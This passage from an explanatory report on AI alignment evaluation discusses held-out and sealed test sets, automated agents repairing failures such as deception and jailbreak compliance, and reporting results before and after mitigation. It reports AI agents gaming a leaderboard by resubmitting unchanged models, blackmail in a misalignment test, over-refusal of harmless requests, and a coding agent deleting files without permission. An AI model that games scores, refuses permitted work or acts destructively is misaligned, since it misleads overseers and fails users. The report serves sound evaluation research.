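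Anthropic also says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations, because it was trained on scenarios similar to the test. Anthropic did not train later models on those scenarios, but their training data may have included descriptions of the published test. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for their experiments partly because Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the study, so their pretraining data could not have included the scenario. Models may also recognise a test that their training data did not describe, as the earlier discussion of evaluation awareness showed.

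Kutasov and colleagues call the blackmail test held-out because it lay outside the rest of their training material. But they also used it to compare many versions of that material and choose the best. This makes it a test for choosing the fix, in the terms of the table above, so the 1% may be somewhat too favourable even for the advice data. The broader assessment is better evidence that the improvement carries over, but it covers a limited set of failures. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests don't include.

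### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) separated these uses of a test more strictly. They had AI agents try to fix ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes and saw its score. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

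The tests had different roles:

1. The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions.
2. A further benchmark stayed hidden from the agents. The researchers used it to choose among the leading methods.
3. Petri, a tool in which one AI model audits another over several turns of conversation, served as the final test. Nobody used its results to select a method for the main experiments.

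Chen and colleagues scored each method on each benchmark by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all the benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30%, rather than the 50% a simple average would give. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

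The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method with the highest score did better than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues took these results from the top of the leaderboard rather than from the methods they had chosen with the hidden benchmark, so that choice did not inflate the results. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods made the models safer for almost every failure and conversation length.

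This is good evidence that a repair guided by tests can carry over to new tests, but not that the improvement will be as large on them. The reported scores on the original benchmarks are the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, and Chen and colleagues note that taking the maximum of so many noisy results biases the scores upwards. The same bias affects their comparison with 28 human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

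Some of the agents tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping it would score higher by chance. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were resubmissions of this kind. One resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result. A human team that reruns a borderline test until the model passes introduces the same error.

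### What happened with only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues also had a team of agents work on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take over a model, with just one benchmark to guide them. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents had not optimised, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%. It closed 69.4% of the gap on a third, which the main study had kept hidden.

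If the researchers had checked only this third benchmark, the method would have seemed to fix the problem in general. A single held-back test can be similar enough to the original to miss the same failures, which is a good reason to hold back several.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks had the same problem. Three teams each worked with a different benchmark, and the typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimising. Each winning model's average score on the three benchmarks it had not seen barely differed from the untrained model's. In two of the teams, the methods with the best scores often made the model refuse harmless requests too. The most extreme model answered 6% of harmless requests, against a required minimum of 58%. A separate check excluded these methods, which would have ranked highly on the jailbreak benchmark alone.

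Even when several benchmarks are used, further improvement on them may stop improving results on other tests. For two failures, the researchers ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Petri's scores here run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's rank on the original benchmarks | Deception, Petri score | Prompt injection, Petri score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
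| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For both failures, most of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. The top-ranked method for deception scored much better on the benchmark than the middle method but was no safer in the audit. Goodhart's law predicts this flattening, but Chen and colleagues point out that small models may have little room left to improve, or that further gains may be smaller but not zero. With four methods for each failure, they can't tell which explanation is right.

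In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve the Petri score of an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap on Petri. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic describes the best solution as roughly 15,000 times more data-efficient than its production procedure. But the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main study, where the agents had optimised something else. It is the best result on the measure that guided the search, and it covers only ten failures. Anthropic says it did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

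### Three sets of tests

Kutasov and colleagues describe a process that Anthropic now uses as standard: find the likely cause of a failure, test that explanation, look for solutions that carry over to a held-out evaluation, and then apply them in a large training run while watching for side effects. A developer can make the final result easier to trust by adding a test that has no influence on the search:

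1. Before starting the repair, divide the available scenarios into a diagnosis set, a selection set and a sealed set.
2. Use the diagnosis set to find out what went wrong. Staff can read every answer in it and train on similar material.
3. Use the selection set to compare possible fixes, and log every attempt, including those that fail.
4. Choose one fix and freeze the model, its system prompt and its filters.
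5. Ask whoever holds the sealed set to run it on both the old and the new version.
6. If the new version fails, treat that sealed set as a diagnosis set from then on, and use a fresh one for the next attempt.

The last step is the easiest to neglect. If a useless fix has a 5% chance of passing the sealed test by luck, a developer who tries ten such fixes has a 40% chance of at least one pass. A fresh test set prevents the answers to one test from shaping the next fix, but it does not remove this risk, so the developer also has to report the number of attempts.

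Dividing the scenarios at random is not enough if they all come from one template. In the coding agent example, every set would contain a folder called "production", and an agent that had learned only the name would pass all three. Chen and colleagues required their hidden benchmarks to test the same mechanism as the original ones with different material. Lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie may need different fixes, so a sealed test of the second would be a poor check on a fix for the first. For the coding agent, the sealed set could use databases or cloud storage instead of folders, as long as the agent still has to decide whether to ask before destroying something. Some of the scenarios could be replications of incidents at other companies.

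Somebody other than the developer should hold the sealed set, because staff under pressure to release a model have a reason to look at it. Issues in Science and Technology recommends several evaluators with different incentives, so that no single one becomes too close to the developer. The holder should return an overall result but not the individual answers. If the test runs on the developer's servers, the developer must also agree not to keep the prompts or train on them.

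If a developer has only 20 known examples of a failure and thinks it can't spare any for a sealed set, it could use all 20 for the repair and ask an outside group to write new test scenarios from a description of the failure. This costs money and takes time, but testing on the original 20 would mainly show that the model can now handle those 20.

### Reporting results before and after mitigation

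A single score after the fix doesn't separate changes in the model's own behaviour from the effect of safeguards around it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report safety evaluations both before and after mitigation, meaning without and with their safety measures. Results without these measures show what could happen if someone bypasses or removes them, and results with them show whether they work. The paper also recommends giving government AI security institutes access to models before mitigation, under strict security, so that they can check companies' claims.

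Its example used two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic harmful requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers used the knowledge test as a substitute for testing the models without safeguards, because they had no access to those versions. The example still shows that one number is not enough, since two models with similar scores on the knowledge test complied with harmful requests at very different rates.

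After a repair, a useful report would give both comparisons for all three sets. These invented results show how often a coding agent deletes something without permission:

| Test set | Old model, no filter | New model, no filter | New model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 30% | 2% | 1% |
| Selection | 28% | 8% | 3% |
| Sealed | 27% | 18% | 6% |

On the diagnosis set, retraining appeared to remove 93% of the failures. On the sealed set, it removed a third, lowering the failure rate from 27% to 18%, and the filter stopped two-thirds of the rest, lowering the rate to 6%. As with the approval step discussed earlier, customers need to know the rate with the filter, and a team considering removing it needs to know the rate without it. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 27% to 18% would require about 330 sealed scenarios for each version, or fewer if both versions are tested on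 the same ones.

These percentages don't give the rate of harm in real use, which also depends on how often such situations arise. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of request by that type's share of real conversations. In their example, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of prompts involving hate or toxicity, and the second type was nearly three times as common in a public collection of conversations. Per 100,000 requests of all types, this gave an estimate of about 1 failure involving self-harm and 7 involving hate or toxicity, even though the refusal rates looked similar. These figures estimate exposure rather than injuries, and they assume that the test prompts resemble what users write.

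The developer should also disclose whether it trained on each test or on similar scenarios, whether it used the test to choose the fix, and how many fixes it tried. Kutasov and colleagues' statement about Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 is a good example, because readers can tell from it which blackmail scores to discount. The developer should disclose accidental use too. According to Issues in Science and Technology, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had inadvertently been mixed into the training data.

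An outsider can rerun the old test if the developer has also recorded the exact versions of the model, system prompt, grader and scoring rules, as Yu and colleagues recommend. But the test will gradually become less informative as developers learn from it. Issues in Science and Technology therefore proposes an expiry date for every major evaluation, after which it would count only if someone had shown that it still measures the risk it was designed for.
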